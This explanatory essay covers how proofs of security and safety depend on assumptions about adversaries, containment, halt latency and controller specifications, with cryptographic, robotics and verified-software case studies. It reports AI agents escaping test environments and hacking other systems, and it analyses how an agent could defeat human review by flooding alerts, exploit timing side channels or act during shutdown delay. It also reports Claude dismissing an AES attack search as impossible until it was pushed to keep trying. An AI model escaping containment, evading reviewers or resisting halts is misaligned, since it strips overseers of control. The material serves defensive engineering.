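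The attacker first needs the key's owner to process a huge number of chosen inputs without padding, the formatting that most RSA signature schemes add before signing. Some hardware security modules allow this, but common signature schemes don't. The premise "nobody can forge this signature" therefore depends partly on how the key is deployed, and an operator can check whether the signing device accepts unpadded inputs.

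An assumption about how hard it is to break one key can be much too optimistic for an operator who has thousands. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents found a way to attack many 1,024-bit keys together, so that each additional key takes about 30 times less effort than with earlier methods.

### Hard at every size, or hard at the size in use

"This problem is hard" can mean that the computation needed to solve it grows very quickly with its size, or that solving it takes too much computation at the size used in practice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that solves certain problems about structured lattices. It undermines the first claim about these problems but not the second. Structured lattices have algebraic patterns that make keys smaller, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two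 US standards meant to resist quantum computers, rely on them.

Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, writes that these problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than an exponential like 2ⁿ when n is large. But it is unusable at practical sizes. Researchers who reviewed the paper told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

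*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, compares the attack with older ones. At the standard sizes, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. But under one way of enlarging the schemes, each increase in size would add far less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had expected. Engineers therefore have less reason to rely on longer keys as a response to any future weakness.

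In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted ML-KEM's designers as saying that the best known attacks don't use the lattice's structure. This is still true at the sizes in use, but not at very large ones. Without a size and a date, the premise would look true to some readers and false to others.

Extra structure makes a scheme faster or its keys smaller, but it also gives an attacker more to exploit. Aaronson had asked years earlier why the standards didn't use less structured lattices and accept larger keys. HAWK's designers also took a risk for efficiency, and Ducas says they went "one step too far".

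### The test environment has no route out

Developers test AI agents in isolated environments, and their safety arguments often assume that the environment has no route out. In 2026 this assumption proved false at more than one company.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December, the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

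There is less evidence for containment premises than for cryptographic ones. Cryptographers publish their schemes, and years of attacks by others produce an estimate of the work needed to break them, such as 2¹⁰⁸ operations. Nobody has a comparable estimate for escaping a particular test environment, and the company that built it may be the only one that has tried to break out. No theorem shows that escaping is at least as hard as a problem outsiders have studied, either. Effect exclusivity usually depends on a containment premise.

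The adversary can also improve while the premise is in use. Training is supposed to make a model more capable, so an environment that could contain the model at the start of a run may not contain it at the end, whereas a lattice problem doesn't change during an attack. The premise needs to specify the tested version of the model.

OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. Removing access relies less on assumptions about the model's skill than filtering the connection does. The tests are useful when they find a way out, but finding none is weaker evidence, because the model may have missed a route or not tried very hard.

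### Weakening the attacker to finish the proof

Murray and van Oorschot list three possible meanings of "secure": that a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or every attack feasible for an attacker with specified powers of computation and observation. Academics tend to mean the third.

The person who writes the proof chooses the adversary's powers, which creates the moral hazard mentioned earlier. Suppose an engineer can't prove that a monitor keeps a secret from an agent, because the monitor's response time depends on the secret. She could make the response time constant, but it would be much quicker to assume that the agent has no clock, and a proof checker would accept the result. That assumption would be false for any agent with a shell, because the agent could measure time by running a loop and counting the repetitions.

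It isn't always clear whether somebody has given in to this temptation. One of HAWK's original hardness assumptions was that an attacker couldn't win a certain game by finding a new short vector. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that made the game easy to win, and HAWK's designers changed the rules to exclude vectors from this symmetry. Van Gent and Pulles thought the new rules were plausibly sound if HAWK's main problem was hard. The change may have been a fair correction of a badly stated game, but fewer people had studied the new assumption. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, observes that HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over time while the hardness assumptions beneath them became less clean. The 2026 attack then defeated the main problem, which the rule change had not altered.

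An engineer can also change the system instead of assuming a weaker attacker. Murray and van Oorschot describe how Dowling and Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse the protocol with standard techniques. The proof applies only to the modified protocol, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the extra message stops a real attack.

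To make this temptation easier to resist, the engineer should list the attacker's powers before she starts the proof, basing them on the deployment. If she later removes one, she should record which step of the proof failed while the attacker still had it. A reviewer can then check whether anything about the deployment justifies the removal. If the only reason is that the proof failed, she should report a possible attack, because a failed proof is not evidence that the attacker is weaker.

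### Limits that hold for any adversary

The right premises arguably don't depend on an attacker's skill at all. Information-theoretic limits depend on what the attacker has been able to observe, so they hold however much it can compute.

The standard example is the one-time pad. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random key k of the same length and sends c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ adds each pair of bits without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Suppose the attacker sees c = 10. The message could be 00 with key 10, 01 with key 11, 10 with key 00, or 11 with key 01. The four keys are equally likely, so

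P(m | c) = P(m)

and seeing c tells the attacker nothing about which two-bit message it was. No future algorithm or AI model can change this.

The reply is right about the theorem, but the theorem assumes that the key is random, secret and used only once. If the sender uses the key twice, it cancels out and the attacker can calculate c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂. Kumar's oracle box had a similar weakness, because it relied on random characters that the AI might be able to predict. An engineer who uses a one-time pad no longer has to worry about the attacker's mathematics, but still has to worry about the random number generator and the people who handle the keys.

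Such limits are also hard to achieve in practice, and impossible for some tasks. A one-time pad for a gigabyte of data needs a gigabyte of key, delivered secretly in advance. Public-key signatures can't have this kind of security, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could search for a secret key that matches the public one. Real systems therefore tend to mix the two kinds of premise. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* describes a demonstration by NEC and IBM Japan that used quantum key distribution, a way of sharing keys whose secrecy rests on physics. The parties still identified each other with ML-DSA signatures, which rely on structured-lattice problems being hard to solve. Someone who could forge those signatures could pose as one of the parties despite the physical guarantee.

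For containment, the nearest equivalent is to remove the network hardware, because even a highly skilled adversary can't send data through a cable that isn't there. But "this machine has no network cable" is a much narrower claim than "this machine has no way to communicate", as the circuits that picked up radio signals showed. An engineer can confirm the narrow claim by inspecting the machine, while the broad claim still depends on whether the adversary can find a channel she missed.

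These limits are useful mainly because they replace a question about the adversary's ability with questions about equipment and procedures, which someone can check.

### Date each premise and decide when to review it

For each premise about what an adversary can't do, the engineer should:

1. State the limit and the access the adversary has, for example "fewer than 2⁹⁰ operations, and no unpadded signatures".
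2. Write down the date and the strongest attack known on that date.
3. Name the capability level the premise was judged against: who tried to break it, with which AI models and tools, and for how long.
4. Set an expiry date, and list the events that should trigger an earlier review.
5. Look for a replacement that doesn't depend on the adversary's skill.

In step 3, a failed attempt by an AI model is weak evidence unless the record also shows how much somebody pressed it to keep trying. In a separate project on AES, a widely used cipher, Claude at first wouldn't look for a better attack on a reduced version because it judged improvement to be impossible. After several prompts telling it to keep looking, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. In the HAWK project, one copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

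The expiry date depends on what the premise protects. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies must stop relying on older key-agreement methods in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and on older signatures by the end of 2031. But an attacker can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. If a file must stay secret for ten years and the engineer trusts a cipher only until 2035, she should have stopped using it for such files in 2025.

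There were plenty of reasons to review HAWK early. Researchers broke one of its assumptions in 2024, and in 2025 van Gent and Pulles described what an attacker would need. In May 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for more analysis of the main problem. Warnings can also arrive without a published attack. On 2 December 2026 US agencies urged organisations to move to quantum-resistant cryptography, and thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes this to unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic. The triggers for a review should therefore include official advisories as well as papers.

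A trigger should start a review rather than an automatic replacement, because some alarms are false. A June 2026 paper conjectured a much faster attack on HAWK, but within days Saarinen, with help from AI models, found that one of the paper's assumptions failed in experiments. After the November lattice result, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who already used the standards to do nothing for now, because rushing to change keys or algorithms was more likely to expose their data than the new attack was.

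The table gives some example entries as of December 2026.

| Premise | Evidence | Review when |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a padded 2,048-bit RSA signature | The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored has 896 bits; forgery from unpadded signatures takes about 2⁹⁰ operations | Attacks become ten times cheaper, the signing device starts to accept unpadded inputs, or 2030 ends |
| Nobody can break ML-KEM at its standard sizes | The new quantum algorithm is slower than older attacks, which are themselves impractical | An attack that uses the lattice's structure beats the older ones at these sizes, or NIST changes its advice |
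| The agent can't get out of its test environment | A named model failed to get out, with stated tools, time and prompting | The developer trains the model further, adds a tool, or learns of a flaw in the isolation software |
| The test machine has no network hardware | Somebody opened the machine and looked | Anyone repairs, moves or reconnects it |

If an engineer has to assume something about an adversary's skill, they can at least avoid relying on a single assumption. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 5% chance of failing within ten years and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. The true figure is probably higher, because an AI model good enough to break one scheme may well be able to break the other.

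## Check what the safe system is assumed able to do

A proof may also assume that a safeguard will work as intended, for example that the brakes can stop a car or that a halt order can stop an AI agent. As with the alarm that was supposed to cut the network connection, the proof doesn't cover cases where the safeguard falls short.

### Stopping a car and stopping an agent

A car that brakes from speed v with a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). Suppose a self-driving car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and detects obstacles 60 m ahead. If the engineer assumes that the brakes always deliver 8 m/s², she can prove that the car stops in time, because it needs only 30²/16 = 56.25 m. If the road is slippery and allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 112.5 m, so the proof fails and the car is still moving at 20.5 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. Even on a good road, brakes that engage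 an eighth of a second late use up the spare 3.75 m.

The model wrongly lets the car choose its deceleration, which partly depends on the road. The engineer should instead treat deceleration as part of the environment and prove that the car stops in time for every value from 4 to 8 m/s². That proof fails at 30 m/s but succeeds at any speed up to √(2 × 4 × 60), or about 21.9 m/s. The car therefore has to drive more slowly whenever the road might be slippery. If it detects weak braking only after it starts to brake from 30 m/s, it can no longer stop in time.

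Shutting down an AI agent also takes time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If a formal model treats the halt as instant, proving that no action follows the order is easy. But an agent that takes 10 actions a second could take up to 350 more actions before it stops, and any of them could delete a file or send a message.

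The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so the time needed to notice a problem must be added. If a monitor takes 5 seconds to raise an alarm and a person takes a minute to respond, the total is 100 seconds, or 1,000 actions. Stopping the model's output may also not stop programs the agent has already started on other machines.

The engineer should let the modelled agent do anything its interface permits until the halt takes effect, and prove that the outcome is still acceptable. If she can't prove this, restricting the agent may be easier than speeding up the halt. For example, if the software around the agent enforces a gap of at least two minutes between irreversible actions, the agent can take at most one during a 100-second delay.

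### Specifications that no controller can meet

Controller specifications often take the form "assumptions imply guarantees", as does the verification theorem of Russell and colleagues. The assumptions concern the environment, which is everything outside the controller. A specification is realizable if some controller can meet it in every environment the assumptions allow.

A specification is realizable only if some system can meet it in every case the assumptions allow, so one successful run is not enough. A car travelling at 30 m/s when it detects an obstacle 60 m ahead can stop in time on a dry road. If the assumptions also allow a road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², no software can stop it in time, and the specification is unrealizable.

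An engineer can make a specification realizable by adding an assumption, but it is easy to add a bad one. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example simplified from a hardware design. At each step a controller may receive a request, a cancel signal or both, and it decides whether to send a grant. It has two rules:

1. After every request, there must be a grant at some later step.
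2. After any step with a cancel or a grant, there must be no grant at the next step.

The specification is unrealizable, because a user who sends cancel at every step prevents all further grants. The table lists some assumptions that might repair it.

| Added assumption | Is it enough? | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever sends cancel | Yes | The controller can ignore the cancel signal |
| Cancel is off infinitely often | Yes | It restricts users even when nobody has made a request |
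| Whenever there is a request, cancel is off at that step or a later one | No | Cancel can be off at the step of the request and on forever afterwards |
| Whenever there is a request, cancel is off at some later step | Yes | It restricts users even after the controller has granted the request |
| Whenever there is a request, at some later step cancel is off or there is a grant | Yes | Users have to turn cancel off only if the request is still waiting |

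The third assumption fails by a single step. Suppose a request arrives at step 0 with cancel off, which satisfies the assumption. If the controller waits at step 1, the user can turn cancel on permanently, and the request never gets a grant. If the controller sends a grant at step 1, the user can make a second request at the same step, again with cancel off. Rule 2 forbids a grant at step 2, and the user can keep cancel on from then on, so the second request never gets a grant. An engineer reading the assumption in English could easily miss this.

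The first assumption is the most worrying for safety. If cancel were a stop button, the engineer would have assumed that nobody presses it, and a program that builds controllers automatically could produce one that ignores the button. The specification would be realizable, and the controller would provably meet it.

Chatterjee and colleagues look for assumptions that restrict the environment as little as possible, although sometimes there is no single weakest one. They also require that the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does. Otherwise, the controller may be able to make the assumption false.

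### Controllers that make their assumptions false

In logic, "if A, then G" is true whenever A is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player.

They give an example that also uses requests and grants. It assumes that requests keep coming forever, and that after each request nobody makes another until the controller sends a grant. The controller must send a grant at the step after every request. A controller that never sends a grant satisfies this specification. After the first request, users have to wait for a grant that never comes, so either the requests stop or somebody makes one too early. Either way, one of the assumptions is false, so the controller no longer has to do anything.

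The same thing could happen with human oversight of an AI agent. Suppose the specification requires that no harmful command run for more than two minutes, assuming a reviewer answers every alert within a minute. An agent that sets off thousands of alerts makes that assumption false, and the specification then permits any behavior. For each assumption, the engineer should check whether the controlled system could make it false and, if so, add an unconditional requirement, such as a limit on how many commands can await review at once.

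Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), is a common specification format that partly closes this loophole. It distinguishes safety conditions, which a system can break at a definite moment, from liveness conditions, which require something to happen eventually or infinitely often. The controller must obey its safety conditions as long as the environment obeys its own. This rules out the controller that never sends grants, because that controller breaks a safety condition one step after the first request, before the environment has broken any of its own. But Bloem and colleagues point out that if the specification only requires a grant eventually, the controller can again send none.

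A specification of this form also places no requirements on the system once an assumption has failed for some other reason. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, it could stop serving planes altogether and still meet its specification. A better controller would respond a little more slowly, or turn away only the planes it can't handle.

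### An obstacle that moves out of the way

A faulty controller that an engineer wrote by hand can also be proved safe if the model is wrong. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) describe two modelling errors that allow this in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, and prove conditions that exclude both. They checked their proofs with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, which combines program steps with equations of motion.

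Their example is a self-driving car that has to stop for stationary obstacles. The model repeats four steps:

1. The environment places an obstacle far enough ahead that ordinary braking could still stop the car.
2. The driving system requests an acceleration.
3. The safety controller accepts the request or brakes hard.
4. The car moves for up to T seconds.

The requirement is that the car never passes the obstacle. The assumption in step 1 seems reasonable, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car.

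The safety controller is faulty because it doesn't check whether the car could stop after carrying out a request. It accepts a request if full acceleration for T seconds would not take the car past the obstacle. Suppose the car is stationary, the obstacle is 1 m ahead and T is 1 second. Full acceleration of 2 m/s² would take the car exactly 1 m, so the controller accepts a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later the car has moved 0.9 m and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. To stop in the remaining 0.1 m, it would need to brake at 16.2 m/s², about twice what the car in the first example could do on a good road.

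The model then returns to step 1. With ordinary braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 1.8²/6 = 0.54 m to stop, so the assumption requires the obstacle to be at least 0.54 m ahead. The obstacle was only 0.1 m ahead, so it has to move. The obstacle moves like this whenever the car gets too close, and KeYmaera X accepts a proof that the controller is safe.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every repetition of the loop and implies the requirement. The invariant here is only that the car has not passed the obstacle, so it allows a state in which the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and can't stop.

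To rule out this error, the engineer names something the environment should always be free to do, such as leaving the obstacle where it is. She then proves that the environment can do it in every state the invariant allows. The weak invariant fails this test. A stronger one, that the car can still stop before the obstacle, passes, but the proof of the controller then fails because accelerating can violate the invariant.

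Selvaraj and colleagues repaired the controller by making it also count the distance needed to stop from the speed it might reach. In the example, it needs 1 m for accelerating and 2²/6 = 0.67 m for stopping, but the obstacle is only 1 m ahead, so it rejects the request. The repaired controller passes the test with the stronger invariant but fails with the weaker one, so a controller that isn't faulty can still fail if the invariant is too weak to show that it is safe.

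### A safety controller that never has to act

In the other modelling error, the assumptions rule out every case in which the safety controller would have to act. Selvaraj and colleagues kept the faulty safety controller but required the driving system never to request an acceleration that would take the car further than its stopping distance in one step. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car can't pass it, whatever the safety controller does. The proof succeeds again, but the engineer can learn nothing about the safety controller from it.

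The proof correctly shows that the car as a whole is safe if the driving system obeys its design requirement. The danger is that somebody may rely on the safety controller as a backup when the driving system misbehaves, a case the proof doesn't cover.

The simplest test is to delete the safety controller from the model and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it hasn't verified the controller. Selvaraj and colleagues turn this into a condition the engineer can prove. At least one case must start within the invariant and be such that it would leave if the safety controller did nothing. They split the condition into two parts, which helps locate the faulty assumption. The choices of the environment and the driving system must be able to break the invariant, and the car's motion must not always restore it. The repaired model meets this condition.

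Proving that the model has at least one safe run isn't enough. This check would catch assumptions that contradict each other and so allow no runs, but the model with the idle safety controller would pass because it has many safe runs.

Both conditions concern the logic of the model. Meeting them doesn't show that the real brakes are as strong as assumed, because the braking strengths in these models are constants that the car always achieves. A proof that meets both conditions can therefore still be wrong about a car on a slippery road.

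### Test whether a proof is vacuous

A vacuous proof holds only because its assumptions rule out every case that matters. A proof checker accepts it like any other, so the engineer has to look for vacuity separately, by changing the model or the specification and running the proof again:

- **Try to prove a contradiction from the assumptions.** If this succeeds, they describe no possible situation.
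- **Remove the safeguard.** If the original proof still succeeds, it hasn't verified the safeguard.
- **Replace the requirement with an impossible one.** For a rule about which files an agent may read, the replacement could be "no file read is ever acceptable". If the proof still succeeds, the modelled agent never reads a file.
- **Ask for an example.** The model should contain a run in which the danger arises and the safeguard stops it.

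The second test needs care when a system has two safeguards that are each sufficient. Removing only one leaves the proof intact, so the engineer should remove one before testing the other.

The verification of PocketFlow produced a vacuous safety condition that passed three automatic checks. Moon and Varshney used a pipeline of language models in which one step derives the safety property from a description of the interface and a fixed template. An "information barrier" normally prevents the language model from seeing PocketFlow's code during this step, because it might otherwise write a property that just describes what the code already does. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline without the barrier.

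Before the final verification, each result had to pass three checks:

1. Dafny can parse the file and finds no type errors within 30 seconds.
2. Verification fails if the pipeline reduces the proof's invariant to a basic consistency condition and empties its lemmas.
3. Verification fails if a language model adds a plausible modelling error to the proof file.

The second check is for vacuity, and the third tests whether the proof holds for a good model but fails for a bad one. Both are sensible because a proof that still holds when parts of the model are broken can't have depended on those parts.

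The template suited the file-reading agent but had no fields for what the document-retrieving agent does. With the barrier on, the language model recorded the agent's effects in a template field meant for something similar, so the safety condition had entries to check. Without the barrier, it identified the mismatch and left the field empty. The condition required every entry in the field to obey the policy, and an empty field meets that requirement. The result passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

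The checks missed the problem because they test the part of the proof about the framework's internal rules, and none of them tests whether each safety condition ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney recommend a further check that each condition has at least one entry to examine in some state the model can reach. The impossible-requirement test would also have caught the problem, because with an empty field, Dafny could have proved that every entry is forbidden as easily as that every entry is permitted.

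The barrier happened to help in this case, but Moon and Varshney say it doesn't address the underlying problem, which is that the template doesn't fit. They had only two workflows, so we can't tell from the result how often such conditions occur.

### Leave the environment able to keep its assumptions

When a program builds the controller, an engineer can forbid the controller from meeting its specification by making the assumptions about its environment false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an algorithm that enforces this for liveness assumptions. The controller must leave the environment some way to satisfy them at every point in every run.

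Their example is a robot in a small maze with a narrow passage in the middle. The robot must visit two corners infinitely often. A second robot shares the maze, and the specification assumes that it visits the other two corners infinitely often, so it can't block the passage forever. The standard algorithm, in a tool called slugs, produced a controller that drives the first robot to one of the second robot's corners and parks it there. The second robot then can't reach that corner, which makes the assumption false, so the specification no longer requires the first robot to go anywhere.

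Majumdar and colleagues compared the two algorithms on five mazes. The number of states measures the size of the controller.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 second | 2,144 states, 4 seconds |
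| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

All five controllers from the standard algorithm blocked the other robot, and none from the new algorithm did. The new algorithm was about ten times slower. Much of the difference in the controllers' size comes from the fact that parking a robot is simpler than sharing a maze. When Majumdar and colleagues let the second robot jump over the first, which made blocking impossible, the controllers for the 3 × 20 maze had 3,926 and 6,000 states.

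The method itself assumes that the environment can use whatever way the controller leaves open. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a second robot that must go back and recharge before it can reach its next corner. A controller for the first robot that leaves only the direct route open still blocks the second robot. This shows up only if the model includes the battery.

### Audit the finished controller

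Another remedy is to let the standard algorithm build a controller and then search that controller for places where it stops working toward its goal. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, September 2026) does this for supervisors, which are programs that choose a robot's next action after each success or failure.

A robot can't complete a delivery if every attempt to move fails, so the specification needs an assumption about success. Conner and colleagues first assumed that, infinitely often, the robot either isn't moving or completes a move. This was too weak because the robot had to log each failed move and wasn't moving while it did so. The environment could therefore make every move fail without violating the assumption, which made the specification unrealizable.

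They then added a "pending" flag that turns on when the robot attempts a move and stays on until a move succeeds. The new assumption was that, infinitely often, the flag is off or a move succeeds. This made the specification realizable, but it also let the controller make the assumption false by no longer trying to move after a failed attempt. The flag then stays on and no move can succeed, so the controller no longer has to achieve anything. In one controller, the robot could end up repeatedly trying to put down an item without ever moving to another place.

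The auditor searches the controller's state graph for cycles from which no path leads to the goal. Conner and colleagues ran 44 trials of the delivery task with the pending flag, using two ways of encoding the robot's actions and 22 orderings of the variables. All 44 specifications were realizable, but the auditor found such a cycle in every controller and blocked them all before they could become executable programs.

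Conner and colleagues added a liveness requirement that the controller keep retrying in one version of the delivery task, but the tool produced the same controller, including the trap. A false assumption releases the controller from the new requirement as well as the old one. They suggest making retries a safety rule instead, with explicit conditions for giving up.

Controller size is not a reliable warning sign. In the maze, the controllers that blocked the other robot were unusually small, but in the delivery task, the controllers with traps had about twice as many states as those that passed the audit.

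Conner and colleagues also used an earlier test, well-separation, which checks the specification before a controller is built. It replaces the controller's goal with an impossible one, so the controller can win only by making an assumption false. If it can still win, the specification has a loophole. This resembles the impossible-requirement test for vacuity, but it is meant to show what the controller could do to its environment.

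The two tests can give different results. The specifications for a coffee machine and a river-crossing puzzle had the same loophole when they used the pending flag, but the controllers the tool built for them passed the audit. The well-separation test can also flag problems that don't affect the finished controller. In the delivery task, it flagged an assumption that the robot never carries two items, because the test doesn't account for the rule that stops the controller from picking up a second one. Conner and colleagues rewrote that assumption in seven versions of the specification. Five then passed, and the tool built the same controllers as before. The two with the pending flag still failed both tests.

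For their tool and models, Conner and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption about success. Instead, the controller must infinitely often either reach its goal or observe a failed attempt. This was the only formulation that gave executable controllers with both encodings in all six of their comparisons. The guarantee is weaker, because a robot whose attempts fail forever meets the specification without delivering anything. But this weakness is visible in the requirement itself, and not trying doesn't help the controller meet it.

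A controller that passes the audit never enters a region from which the goal is unreachable, but the robot may still not reach the goal. The audit also assumes that every action on the real robot ends and reports exactly one outcome, so its guarantee wouldn't hold if a gripper dropped an item and reported success. Conner and colleagues tested how the synthesized supervisors respond to reported outcomes on hardware by using them to fly a quadcopter, and they describe this evidence as empirical.

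## Test the model against the real system

No proof can establish that a model matches the real system, so engineers have to test for mismatches. They can't test everything, so it helps to know where mismatches tend to occur. The best evidence of this comes from researchers who spent years looking for bugs in software that others had verified.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even if some crash or messages go missing. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by running the servers while a test program disturbed the network and the disk.

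| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one network read returns a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a client program tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
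| Protocols | 0 | |

The protocols, the rules that keep the computers consistent, are hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems during a search that took more than eight months, and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

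One of the 11 shim-layer bugs involved verified code. When a Verdi server falls behind, another server runs a function that lists the requests the first one missed. Verdi generates this function from verified code, but the function runs out of stack memory and crashes if the first server is more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't prevent this because it didn't account for the function's memory use.

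The study was small and didn't cover the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so it isn't evidence that those parts are free of bugs. Most of the errors it found were in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts meet. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

### Random programs for a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This comparison works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

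In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of its translation correct. Csmith found six bugs in its unverified front end, which does the first stage of the translation. In one program, CompCert mistranslated the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x). The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the translated program treated it as false. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction stores a number in 16 bits, but the model didn't limit its size. The next tool in the chain rejected the oversized numbers, so these errors were at least visible.

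Csmith found bugs in all the other compilers' middle stages, which rearrange programs to make them faster. It found none in CompCert's, even after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

Both studies suggest that proofs are very effective for the code and properties they cover. They also suggest starting tests of a verified system with the unverified code around the verified code and the model of whatever lies outside it.

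### The Wi-Fi proof that left out key installation

WPA2 is the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks were using in 2017. Researchers had published a security proof for its handshake, the four messages with which a phone and a router agree on an encryption key, and for more than a decade nobody found an attack on it other than guessing the password. Then Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, described the KRACK attack, which works as follows:

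1. After the third message, the phone installs the key, which means that it starts to encrypt with it. It also sets a packet counter to zero. The encryption of each packet depends on the key and the counter, so the phone must never use the same counter value twice with one key.
2. The phone sends the fourth message to confirm the installation, but an attacker blocks it.
3. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
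4. The phone installs the same key again and resets the counter to zero. Its next packets reuse old counter values, and the attacker can decrypt them in much the same way as messages from a reused one-time pad.

The proof covered the secrecy of the key and the identities of the phone and router. Both properties still hold during the attack, because the attacker never learns the key. The model didn't include key installation, so it placed no limit on how often a phone could install the same key. A separate proof covered the encryption, but nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together.

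Vanhoef got the idea while checking an operating system's Wi-Fi code for another paper. He wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

The first repairs were justified by informal arguments, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around the repairs. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) built the first model detailed enough to include the KRACK attacks. It covers key installation, repeated messages, packet counters and a power-saving mode, and it lets the attacker exploit a reused counter value. They showed that the attacks work in the model without countermeasures and proved that certain later countermeasures prevent them.

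Engineers can test any model with known attacks. If an attack works on an unpatched system but is impossible in the model of that system, the model is missing something.

### Test the interfaces first

Fonseca and colleagues turned their findings into a set of testing tools called PK. Some of its tests leave out the verified code and connect a small program directly to the shim layer. The program checks an assumption that the verified code relies on, such as that messages between servers arrive unchanged. Meanwhile, another tool duplicates and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns errors for no reason, to create the most difficult conditions that the operating system's rules allow.

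PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But its developers built it after finding those bugs, so this result doesn't show what share of new bugs it would detect.

In an agent framework such as PocketFlow, the interfaces to test are the code that turns the AI's output into an `Action` and the code that carries out the resulting event. A tester could supply malformed output, or a tool that does its job and then reports failure. The tester should also have the operating system log every file and network operation, and compare that log with the events the framework recorded. Any operation without a matching event is a counterexample to effect exclusivity.

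### Run the model and the system on the same inputs

An engineer can test the transfer condition, that every real run is also a run of the model, one run at a time. Fox and Myreen, in *A Trustworthy Monadic Formalization of the ARMv7 Instruction Set Architecture*, did so for their ARM processor model in 2010, using three circuit boards with real ARM chips. For each test, they:

1. generated a random instruction and worked out its effect in the model;
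2. chose random inputs, often including values such as 0 that tend to cause trouble;
3. ran the instruction on a board;
4. compared the contents of the chip's registers with the model's prediction.

The tests ran at about five a second, and *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) gives their total as 281,307. They exposed several errors in the model. For example, an instruction that should copy the lowest bits of one register into another copied bits from the wrong position in the model.

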